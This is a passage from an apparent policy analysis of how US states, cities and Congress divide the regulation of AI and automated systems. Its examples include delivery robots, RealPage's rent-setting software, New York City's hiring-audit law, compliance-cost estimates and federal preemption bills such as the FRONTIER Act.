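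State legislatures have often taken both decisions away from cities. Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017 and Idaho the second, and legislators in both states drafted the laws with Starship Technologies, which makes the robots, according to Route Fifty's *Food Delivery Robots Gaining Popularity* (2021). Virginia raised its weight limit from 50 pounds to 500 in 2020. Missouri allows robots on every sidewalk in the state at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the copy of its statute on Counsel Stack. A robot at Virginia's weight limit and Missouri's speed limit would hit someone with about 36 times the energy of a Jersey City robot at full speed.

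The Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Code 2026, Section 321O.7* (2026) goes further by barring local governments from adding fees, licences, or limits on a robot's hours or areas of operation, except where the section specifically authorises them. Local police can still enforce the state's own rules. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, robots on the sidewalk have the rights and duties of pedestrians but must yield to people on foot. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* is largely limited to explaining that Virginia's code allows the robots and that operators must carry $100,000 of insurance.

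San Francisco banned sidewalk robots in 2017, though it later let the delivery company Postmates test one, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Hoboken, New Jersey, allows them but forbids them to store personal information. Rules like Hoboken's would be hard to pass under a law like Iowa's. The need for a uniform product can justify a state limit on weight or speed, but it doesn't explain why a city council shouldn't be able to keep robots off one crowded street at noon.

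### How a shared program can raise rents

Rent-setting programs recommend what a landlord should charge for each apartment. The best known is RealPage's. In 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its program let competing landlords share confidential data and align their rents.

Suppose a neighbourhood has two buildings with 100 flats each, and 180 households want to live there. Each owner can charge $2,000 or $1,900 a month. If the rents are equal, each building gets 90 households. If one is cheaper, it fills up and the other gets the remaining 80.

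| Monthly rents | Income of building A | Income of building B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| A charges $1,900, B charges $2,000 | $190,000 | $160,000 |
| Both charge $1,900 | $171,000 | $171,000 |

Each owner earns more by charging $1,900, whatever the other does, so competition brings both rents down. But both owners might use the same program, which has current data on rents and empty flats in both buildings. If it recommends $2,000 to each and both accept, each owner earns $9,000 a month more than under competition, and every household pays $100 more.

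RealPage replies that its customers can reject any recommendation and that the program suggests cuts as well as increases, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). In the example, owner A can cut the rent and gain $10,000 in the first month. But the cut will show up in the program's data at once, and the program can recommend that B match it. If B does, A then earns $9,000 a month less than if both had stayed at $2,000, so by the third month A has lost money overall. Current private data can therefore keep rents high without anyone forcing a landlord to do anything.

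Private data can also push rents down. RealPage's lawyer told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent, so a program that uses the actual rents recommends lower ones. That is plausible, since a landlord who sees only rivals' advertised rents will overestimate the market. It is a weaker defence of the features that the Justice Department said were designed to limit rent decreases. One RealPage executive also spoke of the "greater good in everybody succeeding", Newsday reported. By January 2026, 26 groups of landlords and managers had agreed to pay tenants $141.8 million, but settlements do not establish how much the program raised rents.

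### The city bans

Tenants can see that their rent has gone up, but not that a program recommended the increase or whose data it used. Cities learned about the problem mostly from lawsuits. The City of Berkeley (2025) passed an ordinance that March, citing the tenants' class actions and the federal case as grounds for acting and explaining that it did not want to wait years for the courts. Federal lawyers and private plaintiffs found the harm because they could demand records from RealPage, which makes such a program, and a city could then write a rule faster than they could finish a trial.

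San Francisco's ban on algorithmic rent pricing took effect first, in October 2024. As of August 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 local bans, one of which starts in January 2027. Most cover programs that use competitors' private data. Penalties vary widely. A San Francisco landlord can owe up to $1,000 per flat per month, or $1.2 million for a year's use in a 100-flat building. Providence, Rhode Island, can charge up to $500 a day.

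Berkeley's ordinance also made it unlawful to sell or license such a program to a landlord in the city, according to JD Supra's *RealPage Opens New Front in Algorithmic Pricing Challenges*. RealPage sued on 2 April 2025, arguing that a rent recommendation is speech and that the ban violated the First Amendment, which limits cities, states and Congress alike. It did not argue preemption. At a hearing two weeks later, the judge said she needed to know more about how the program worked and declined to block the ordinance, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025). Berkeley still agreed to delay enforcing it, according to Mealey's' *Stay Of AI Rent Pricing Rule Eliminates Need For Restraining Order*.

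In July the City of Berkeley (2025) redrafted the ban. It took effect in January 2026, and RealPage dropped its suit for good that month. The lawsuit helped delay the ban by about nine months, although no court ruled on the free speech question. RealPage probably had less to lose by the time it dropped the suit, because it had already agreed to change its program nationwide.

Nagaram, in *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*, thought the suit had discouraged other governments from passing bans. It may have deterred some, but 11 of the 14 bans on Morgan Lewis's list are in places other than Berkeley and have starting dates after the suit began. (Minneapolis had passed its ban earlier.)

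### States, the federal settlement and free speech

The Justice Department announced the proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. Under its terms, the program may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train the underlying models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. In the example, B's program would then have no private record of A's cut to respond to. RealPage also may not model local effects in any area smaller than a state. It must remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases and accept a court-appointed monitor.

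A city can stop its own landlords from using RealPage's program, but the Justice Department's settlement changed the program for landlords everywhere, which no city could have achieved. In practice the settlement works as a floor, although nobody designed it as one, because it leaves room for stricter local rules. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* warns companies that the settlement is not a safe harbour, and Morgan Lewis advises landlords to check each city's definitions separately.

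California and New York both passed state laws on rent-setting software in October 2025. New York's covers software that draws on data from several unrelated landlords, and treats violations as antitrust offences. RealPage sued within weeks, making a free speech argument that a city had also faced. New York's greater powers as a state did not protect it from that argument. In 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan found the company "marginally" likely to win and temporarily blocked part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has asked the judge to reconsider (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

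Tenants began suing under the local bans in the summer of 2026, in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia. Morgan Lewis thinks these suits may be easier to win than antitrust claims. Antitrust plaintiffs have to show that landlords coordinated, but under some of the ordinances, showing that a landlord used a forbidden program may be enough. Providence itself sued the owner of one apartment building. But the cities still depend on what others discovered, because the new suits rely heavily on facts that came out in the earlier RealPage litigation.

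### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make companies produce the information themselves. Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor review it every year, post the results online and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

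The audit compares how often the software favours different groups. If it passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

The main study of the law is *Null Compliance* (2024). Its researchers drew 391 employers at random from a pool of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, the top providers of internships, and employers they already knew had posted audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these companies' websites and job advertisements as an applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

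| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have sent notices to applicants privately. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. Two companies could use the same program but give its scores different weight, so that the law covered only one of them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

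The audits that employers published look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market would fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fine.

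The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, covers the two years to June 2025 and is harder to dismiss. The auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department received only two complaints in those two years, according to a technology firm's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

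The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. A lack of expertise within city government was not the main reason for the difference, because the department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither. The department took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

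Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. A city that waits for complaints will learn little about hiring software, because rejected applicants seldom know that a program scored them.

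This is the clearest evidence that a government can be close to a harm and still lack the capacity to deal with it. The city also struggles to keep track of its own software. City & State (2026) reported that a follow-up state audit in August 2026 found the city still lacked a full inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, though the city's technology office replied that its latest annual list was the longest yet.

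### The same department and DoorDash

The department has done much better on delivery workers' pay. Dozens of workers reported that DoorDash had paid them late or not at all, and a workers' organisation helped them file complaints. The department then used detailed pay data to look for other cases. In September 2026 DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million, most of it to more than 260,000 workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (*Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026).

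Delivery workers know when they haven't been paid, and city staff can check payroll records against the minimum rate. Under Local Law 144, job applicants usually don't know they've been harmed, and the employer decides whether the rule applies. A new division of data specialists also helps, and the department is developing software that will let delivery workers send it their trip and pay records directly. Nothing comparable exists yet for job applicants, who have no such records to send.

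Staff and money matter too. The department's budget and staff have grown under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Few other cities could quickly do the same, and even in New York the added resources have yet to produce results under the hiring law.

### State AI laws that bind cities

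Some states' general AI statutes now limit what cities can do. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, preempts any local ordinance or rule on the use of AI systems. The act forbids a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. For most uses of AI by private companies, it comes close to preempting local rules without setting a state standard.

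An Austin version of Local Law 144 would almost certainly be invalid under the act. A ban on rent-setting programs would have a slightly better chance if the city wrote it as a rule against landlords sharing private data, with or without software. Richardson's council could not regulate the use of RealPage's program as AI, even though the company is based there.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, is much narrower. It regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models and preempts local rules adopted since the start of that year only if they specifically concern how those developers manage catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone kill dozens of people. The theory supports that choice, because a catastrophe would reach far beyond one city and a council has no special knowledge of how to prevent it. SB 53 doesn't affect the local bans on rent-setting algorithms in Berkeley,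 San Diego and Santa Ana, because they deal with different conduct.

### Software with no local address

Suppose a company in another state, with no office, car or robot in the city, sells an AI agent that negotiates rents with tenants by phone. The council's simplest step is to regulate the landlords who use it, as the bans on rent-setting software do. The council could also require landlords to name their pricing and negotiating software when they register a property. The city would then have a list of which landlords use which software, which New York lacks for employers and hiring tools.

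A rule aimed at the deployer can work even if the developer changes nothing. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City because of the law. Local rules are easier to obey when a company can switch software off in one place, but that doesn't help applicants in other cities.

Cities have a harder time regulating developers than the local businesses that use their software. *Null Compliance* assumed that New York could regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Berkeley's ordinance went further by covering the sale of the program to local landlords. Three of the new tenant suits, two in Seattle and one in Philadelphia, name RealPage as a defendant alongside a landlord, so courts may soon have to decide how far such ordinances reach.

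If residents deal with the agent directly, without a local business between them and the developer, the city has to rely on consumer protection law. New York's consumer department claims authority over companies that serve the city's consumers, even if they operate elsewhere. It can issue subpoenas and sue for refunds and penalties when a company deceives people. The city council has banned prices personalised with customers' data, and the department has proposed a rule on AI chatbots. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, expects free speech challenges to pricing laws of this kind.

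For now, the department must complete a long rulemaking before it can challenge a practice that is merely unfair. A bill introduced on 12 November 2026 would remove that step. A small town without a consumer agency would have to send its complaints to the state attorney general, who might have heard the same ones from other towns.

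## How costly is a patchwork of state and local rules?

A company that wants to obey a rule has to find it, understand it, change its product and keep records. Much of that work costs the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a million, so small firms pay more per customer. This is one part of the main argument for ceilings. Another is that one strict state can set the rule for every state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which wanted Congress to suspend state AI laws, argued that even states without such laws would get limited products, because companies want to sell one version nationwide. Two states might also demand opposite things, so that no single product could be legal in both.

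F, the cost of each extra rule in the three-city example, would be high if all this were true of most rules. A uniform standard could then be worth having even if it suited few places well.

### What the estimates count

There seems to be no independent estimate of what differing American AI laws cost companies. The nearest is a Canadian study, *SCITUS* (2026), which collected data from 15 organisations, ten of them public bodies. Organisations that dealt with each jurisdiction separately spent 192 to 256 hours assessing one AI system for four jurisdictions, or about 48 to 64 hours for each. They spent another 40 to 60 hours a year keeping up with changes. Outside experts, if needed, cost $45,000 to $75,000 per system. These organisations also missed 15% of the requirements on average, so a patchwork can leave the public less protected and cost companies more.

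However, 60% to 70% of the content was the same across the sets of documents. If an organisation could reuse that share, four jurisdictions would take about twice as much effort as one, not four times as much. *SCITUS* proposes a framework for reusing work in this way, so its researchers had some reason to make the separate approach look laborious.

The American figures are much larger and come from groups that want preemption. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates what the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress blocked state AI regulation. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

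Of the $600 billion, $561 billion is extra tax revenue and almost none is compliance cost. CCIA took a forecast from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP 1.5% by 2035. It multiplied each year's gain by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects, and credited the whole amount to preemption. That is right only if, without preemption, AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years. CCIA explains why differing laws might slow the spread of AI, for instance by delaying launches, but not why they would stop it. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the lost tax would be $56 billion.

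The other $39 billion is a saving on federal contracts. CCIA's own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. CCIA assumed that preemption would raise adoption by 20%, multiplied the two to get 3%, and applied that to $1.3 trillion of professional services. It gives no evidence for the 20%. The calculation is also correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If adoption rose by a fifth, from 40 workers in every 100 to 48, the saving would be about $16 billion. Trevor Wagener, the CCIA economist who wrote the estimate, has also published an estimate of up to $269 billion, with larger savings on contracts and much less tax revenue. The $600 billion estimate doesn't count any benefits of the state laws.

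The usual estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state privacy laws is more than $1 trillion over ten years, from Castro, Dascoli and Diebold's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (ITIF, 2022). They counted the privacy restrictions that each state passed between 2003 and 2021, weighted them by how much each industry relies on data, and compared the result with the industry's profits. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39% fall in profits. They then assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws within 15 years and added up what businesses would lose because of laws in states other than their own.

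ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) presents its $1 trillion estimate as the extra cost of state laws over a single federal one. But its model adds a share of every other state's restrictions to a state's own without measuring whether the laws differ, so 50 identical laws would produce the same total as 50 contradictory ones of equal strictness. In the model, a company that has built a tool for deleting Californians' data pays again for Virginians, although it could use the same tool.

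Profits are also a poor measure of the cost to the country. If a company hires a privacy officer, its profit falls by the officer's salary, but that salary is income for the officer. Castro and colleagues count the whole fall in profit as lost GDP. They also leave out benefits to customers, such as the modest drop in identity theft that Romanosky and colleagues found after states passed breach-notice laws. Castro and colleagues control for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states.

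They estimated that small businesses would lose $20 billion to $23 billion a year, but they divided the total according to payroll, so that share reflects only small firms' size and doesn't show that they suffer more. They also expected 32 states to have privacy laws by the fifth year. In May 2026, a little over four years after they published, BSA's *2026 Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026) counted 22.

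A third kind of estimate measures the cost of a strict law but is presented as the cost of a patchwork. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI act would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion. A federal law with the same duties would impose similar costs in every state. Colorado's act never took effect, because a court blocked it in April 2026 and the legislature replaced it with a narrower law.

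### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

If rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest and obey them all. Companies can mostly do this with state privacy laws. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) calls the patchwork unworkable in the long term, but its comparison of 21 state laws shows how similar they are. Nineteen share one definition of personal data, and all 21 let people see, move and delete their data.

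Following California's rules alone isn't enough, though. California defines sensitive data most broadly, but it doesn't require companies to get consent before collecting it, and 18 of the other states do. A company can satisfy both by getting consent for everything California counts as sensitive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the remaining cost to reconciling twenty definitions of "sale" and "sensitive data". This legal work weighs most on small firms, but state laws generally cover only companies above a certain size or volume of data, and Minnesota, Nebraska and Texas exempt small businesses outright.

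The Chamber of Commerce is right that people in other states pay part of the cost when companies follow the strictest state's rule. Suppose one state's chatbot rule would cost a company $1 million a year to follow there, or $5 million to follow nationwide. If a separate version for that state costs another $2 million, the company will make one, for a total of $3 million, and customers elsewhere will notice no change. If a separate version costs $6 million, the company will apply the rule everywhere, including in states that rejected it. The rule then hurts people in other states if it is bad, but helps them if their own legislature was too slow to act. Congress could override a bad rule without stopping states from making others.

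A conflict like the one over avocados arises only when one law requires what another forbids. CCIA warns of such conflicts but gives no example. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) suggests that rules in New York City, Colorado and the European Union may call for incompatible kinds of fairness in hiring software.

Two states could adopt rules that a perfectly accurate program cannot satisfy together. Suppose one state required hiring software to pass women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and another required it to treat equally qualified men and women the same. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, a perfectly accurate program passes 60 men and 40 women. The women's rate is 67% of the men's, which breaks the first rule. Passing eight unqualified women as well would satisfy that rule but break the second,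 because no unqualified men passed. The software could obey both rules only by judging applicants less accurately, for instance by passing 30% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

New York City and Colorado do not have these conflicting rules. New York's hiring law sets no minimum ratio. Colorado's replacement law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to disclose their use of automated decisions and to offer an appeal to a human where commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Even if the two places adopted such rules, an employer could use different settings for jobs in each. It would be unable to comply with both laws only if they covered the same job, such as a remote post open to applicants in both places.

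### How many AI laws conflict?

Campaigners for preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the legislation-tracking company MultiState, counted 1,136 in 2025. By 21 November, 136 had become law, and only 26 of those placed duties on private developers or deployers. Most of the others dealt with deepfakes, government's own use of AI, or study groups. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, found that 12 states enacted 33 such laws on private developers or deployers from 2023 to 2025, out of 276 state AI laws in total. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 for the same years, in 14 states. The counts differ because the groups define an AI law differently, but each is a few dozen at most.

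Judging by MultiState's descriptions, none of the 26 laws requires anything that another forbids. Maryland and Nebraska bar insurers' reviewers from denying care based on AI alone, and Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions. An insurer can obey all three by having a person decide. Several states require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and a chatbot that always does so should satisfy them all.

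The two rules that come closest to conflicting concern mental health. New York requires AI companions to have a protocol for users who talk about harming themselves, while Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect a client's mental state. The rules could conflict if a therapist gave clients a companion chatbot, but Illinois bars therapists from using AI to talk with clients in that way.

Short descriptions can hide conflicting definitions, and the 26 laws are only from 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen of them regulate companion chatbots, and most of these build on the California and New York laws. The main dispute is over age checks, and Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strong ones. A company could check everyone's age, though adults would lose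 some privacy. If another state then banned collecting the documents needed for the check, the company would face a real conflict.

The federal government has not identified many conflicts either. An executive order told the Commerce Department to evaluate "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. The department had not published its evaluation by late June, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

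Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, accepts that small firms' worries may have some basis but thinks Congress should wait for real conflicts. In the 1990s, Congress acted after courts disagreed about when online platforms were liable. Waiting is reasonable while conflicts are hypothetical, but it is less helpful to a company caught in a real one, since Congress took 29 years to fix its mistake on prescreening.

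### Rules that change with location

Some rules differ from place to place without conflicting. A driver who crosses from a 40 mph zone into a 25 mph zone slows down. A robotaxi or drone that tracks its location can likewise adjust to a curfew, a school zone or a ban on one crowded street. Waymo's same-day response to the flooded road in April 2026 suggests that a company can quickly change where its cars drive.

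Someone still has to read each ordinance, turn it into map data and watch for amendments. If this takes 50 hours per city, at an assumed $150 an hour, it would cost $7,500 per city. Fifty hours is near the Canadian figure for assessing an AI system and probably too high for a simple no-go zone. A company with 4,488 vehicles, the size of Waymo's fleet, would pay $750,000 to do this for 100 cities, or $167 per vehicle. A rival with 50 cars in one city would pay $150 per vehicle.

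The small robotaxi firm faces only the rules of the places where it operates, so it is at no disadvantage. A new chatbot company can reach customers in all 50 states on its first day, and at the same rate it would owe $375,000 before it had earned much. The argument about small firms is therefore much stronger for online services than for cars and drones. Online services also have more trouble telling where a customer is.

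Knowing the location does not help with every kind of rule.

| Local rule | Can the company adjust at the boundary? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No robotaxis near a school at 3 p.m. | Yes, with a map | Reading the rule and updating the map |
| Clear a stalled car within 10 minutes | Partly | Staff close enough to reach it |
| Sidewalk robots under 50 pounds | No | A lighter robot, there or everywhere |
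| No training on certain data | Rarely | A separate model, or one retrained for everyone |
| A permit or yearly audit | No | Staff time for each application |

A vehicle's brakes and weight stay the same when it crosses a city line, which is a good reason for one standard on how to build it. The same reasoning applies to training AI, because a developer cannot afford to train a separate powerful model for each state. Complying with several states' reporting rules at once is easier. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. A developer can test its model once and use the results in all three states, though it may have to fill in three sets of forms.

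A car does not always follow a rule that it can look up. When Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes, they had data on which freeway they were on, but they still had to recognise the signs and cones. A city can make such rules easier to follow by sending companies electronic notice of closures, as California's emergency officials now can.

The cost of permits is harder to reduce. If ten cities each required a robotaxi permit, a company would have to answer ten sets of questions about the same software, and knowing where its cars were would not reduce that work.

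## What would the federal AI bills leave to states and cities?

Congress has not passed a general law on which AI rules states and cities may make. Proposals since 2025 from members of both parties and the White House range from barring state rules without replacing them to setting a federal floor that states may exceed.

### The moratorium of 2025

The broadest proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters put into a budget bill in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use and laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. The moratorium would have preempted state laws on a very large scale without setting federal rules to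 replace them.

Supporters of the moratorium cut it from ten years to five, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That autumn, some members of Congress feared that it would return in the annual defence bill. They objected in a letter (Office of Congresswoman Matsui, 2025) that it would stop both states and local governments from enforcing their own AI laws.

### Pressure without a statute

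The White House then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money from a federal broadband programme. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, responded with a bill to repeal the order so that states would not lose funds for passing safeguards (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

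An executive order can direct federal lawyers but cannot displace a state statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made this argument within days of the signing. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Hencely* supports him, stating that state law yields only to the Constitution or a valid federal statute or treaty. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a particular state law conflicts with one of those.

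Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, which dealt with algorithmic bias. A court put the act on hold in April 2026. On 14 May, before either suit was decided, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal government therefore got much of what it wanted without proving that federal law displaced the state's act. The suits were probably not the only reason for the change, since the legislature had amended the act before.

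On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems. According to the draft, federal regulation implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's act wherever the two conflict. The dispute is over whether a law against algorithmic bias conflicts with anything the commission enforces, since few lawyers would deny that federal law overrides a conflicting state law. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would not have to follow the statement, but a company facing a state AI law could cite it.

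### The June draft

In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Any effect on state law would depend on the bill Congress wrote.

The first detailed bipartisan attempt came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had asked for federal data on stalled robotaxis. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have required the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and pay licensed auditors to check their work. In exchange, it would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

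This ban would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the expiry date was meant to keep Congress engaged with the subject. The expiry date might have prevented a delay like the 29-year one over credit prescreening.

The ban covered far more companies than the new duties did. The duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue, while the ban covered "any" AI model. Trahan's office confirmed that the ban would preempt a California law requiring developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have put no federal duty on small developers in place of that law.

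### Developing a model and deploying it

One company trains a model, another may adjust it with further training (fine-tuning), and another may build it into an app. Under the June draft, development meant what a developer does before releasing a model, including setting training goals, training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe to release. States could still have regulated what happened from release onwards, including how companies offer and use products built on the model. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would have counted as the developer of the new version.

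Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. A company could comply by retraining its model or by adding a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. Because the rule covers replies, it seems to regulate a product in use. But if filters worked badly and only retraining could satisfy the rule, the company would argue that the state was regulating development.

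Charlie Bullock, who researches AI law and safety, thinks courts would often accept that argument. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs on humane grounds, but federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If states could avoid preemption by regulating the sale instead of the slaughter, the federal restriction would have very little effect.

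On this reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted Colorado's new law and parts of the Texas AI act, which among other things forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is unsure about the many state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's. These laws impose duties on the companies that operate chatbots, but if filters don't work well enough, some operators could comply only by changing how the model is trained. Whether a chatbot law survives could therefore depend on how well filters work. A judge would have to decide that, and the answer may change from year to year.

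The word "specifically" gives states a counterargument. Bullock accepts that it is narrower than "relating to", the phrase in several older statutes. The draft's protection for rules on deployed products would also have helped the states. His prediction is reasonable, but no existing preemption clause uses the same wording, so courts would have had no close precedent to follow.

Software updates make it harder to separate rules on developing AI from rules on using it. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses more often after a release in August 2025. If Texas had ordered Waymo to test later releases around school buses before installing them, it would have regulated how a developer evaluates a model before release. An order keeping the cars off the road while children were boarding would have regulated only their use. The June draft would have left states more room to stop the cars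 than to require the tests.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the plan over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised version on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

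Section 9 would forbid states and their political subdivisions to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- disclosing information about catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside checks of how developers manage those risks;
- reporting incidents to governments.

Four savings clauses follow. States and cities could still

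- enforce "generally applicable" laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- regulate "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users";
- pass laws for the "protection of minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems";
- make rules on "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments".

The clause on deployers protects a state law only if the law puts no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release".

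The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says section 9 is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful models. This ceiling applies to a small area, most of which the federal duties cover. Colorado's new law and the Texas rules that worried Bullock would mostly fall outside the ceiling because they do not concern catastrophes.

Critics worry about who counts as a developer. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the savings clauses for privacy and civil rights laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. The bill's definition covers anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, even for internal use, and excludes only a company that is "solely a deployer". Waymo and RealPage would be developers because they build the software they sell or run, and so would an employer that built its own hiring software.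 Such companies could argue that a state rule about their service imposes a duty on a developer.

The argument would usually fail, because the ban covers only the three subject areas and most local rules fall outside them. For example, a rule that hiring software must pass a bias audit does not concern catastrophic risk.

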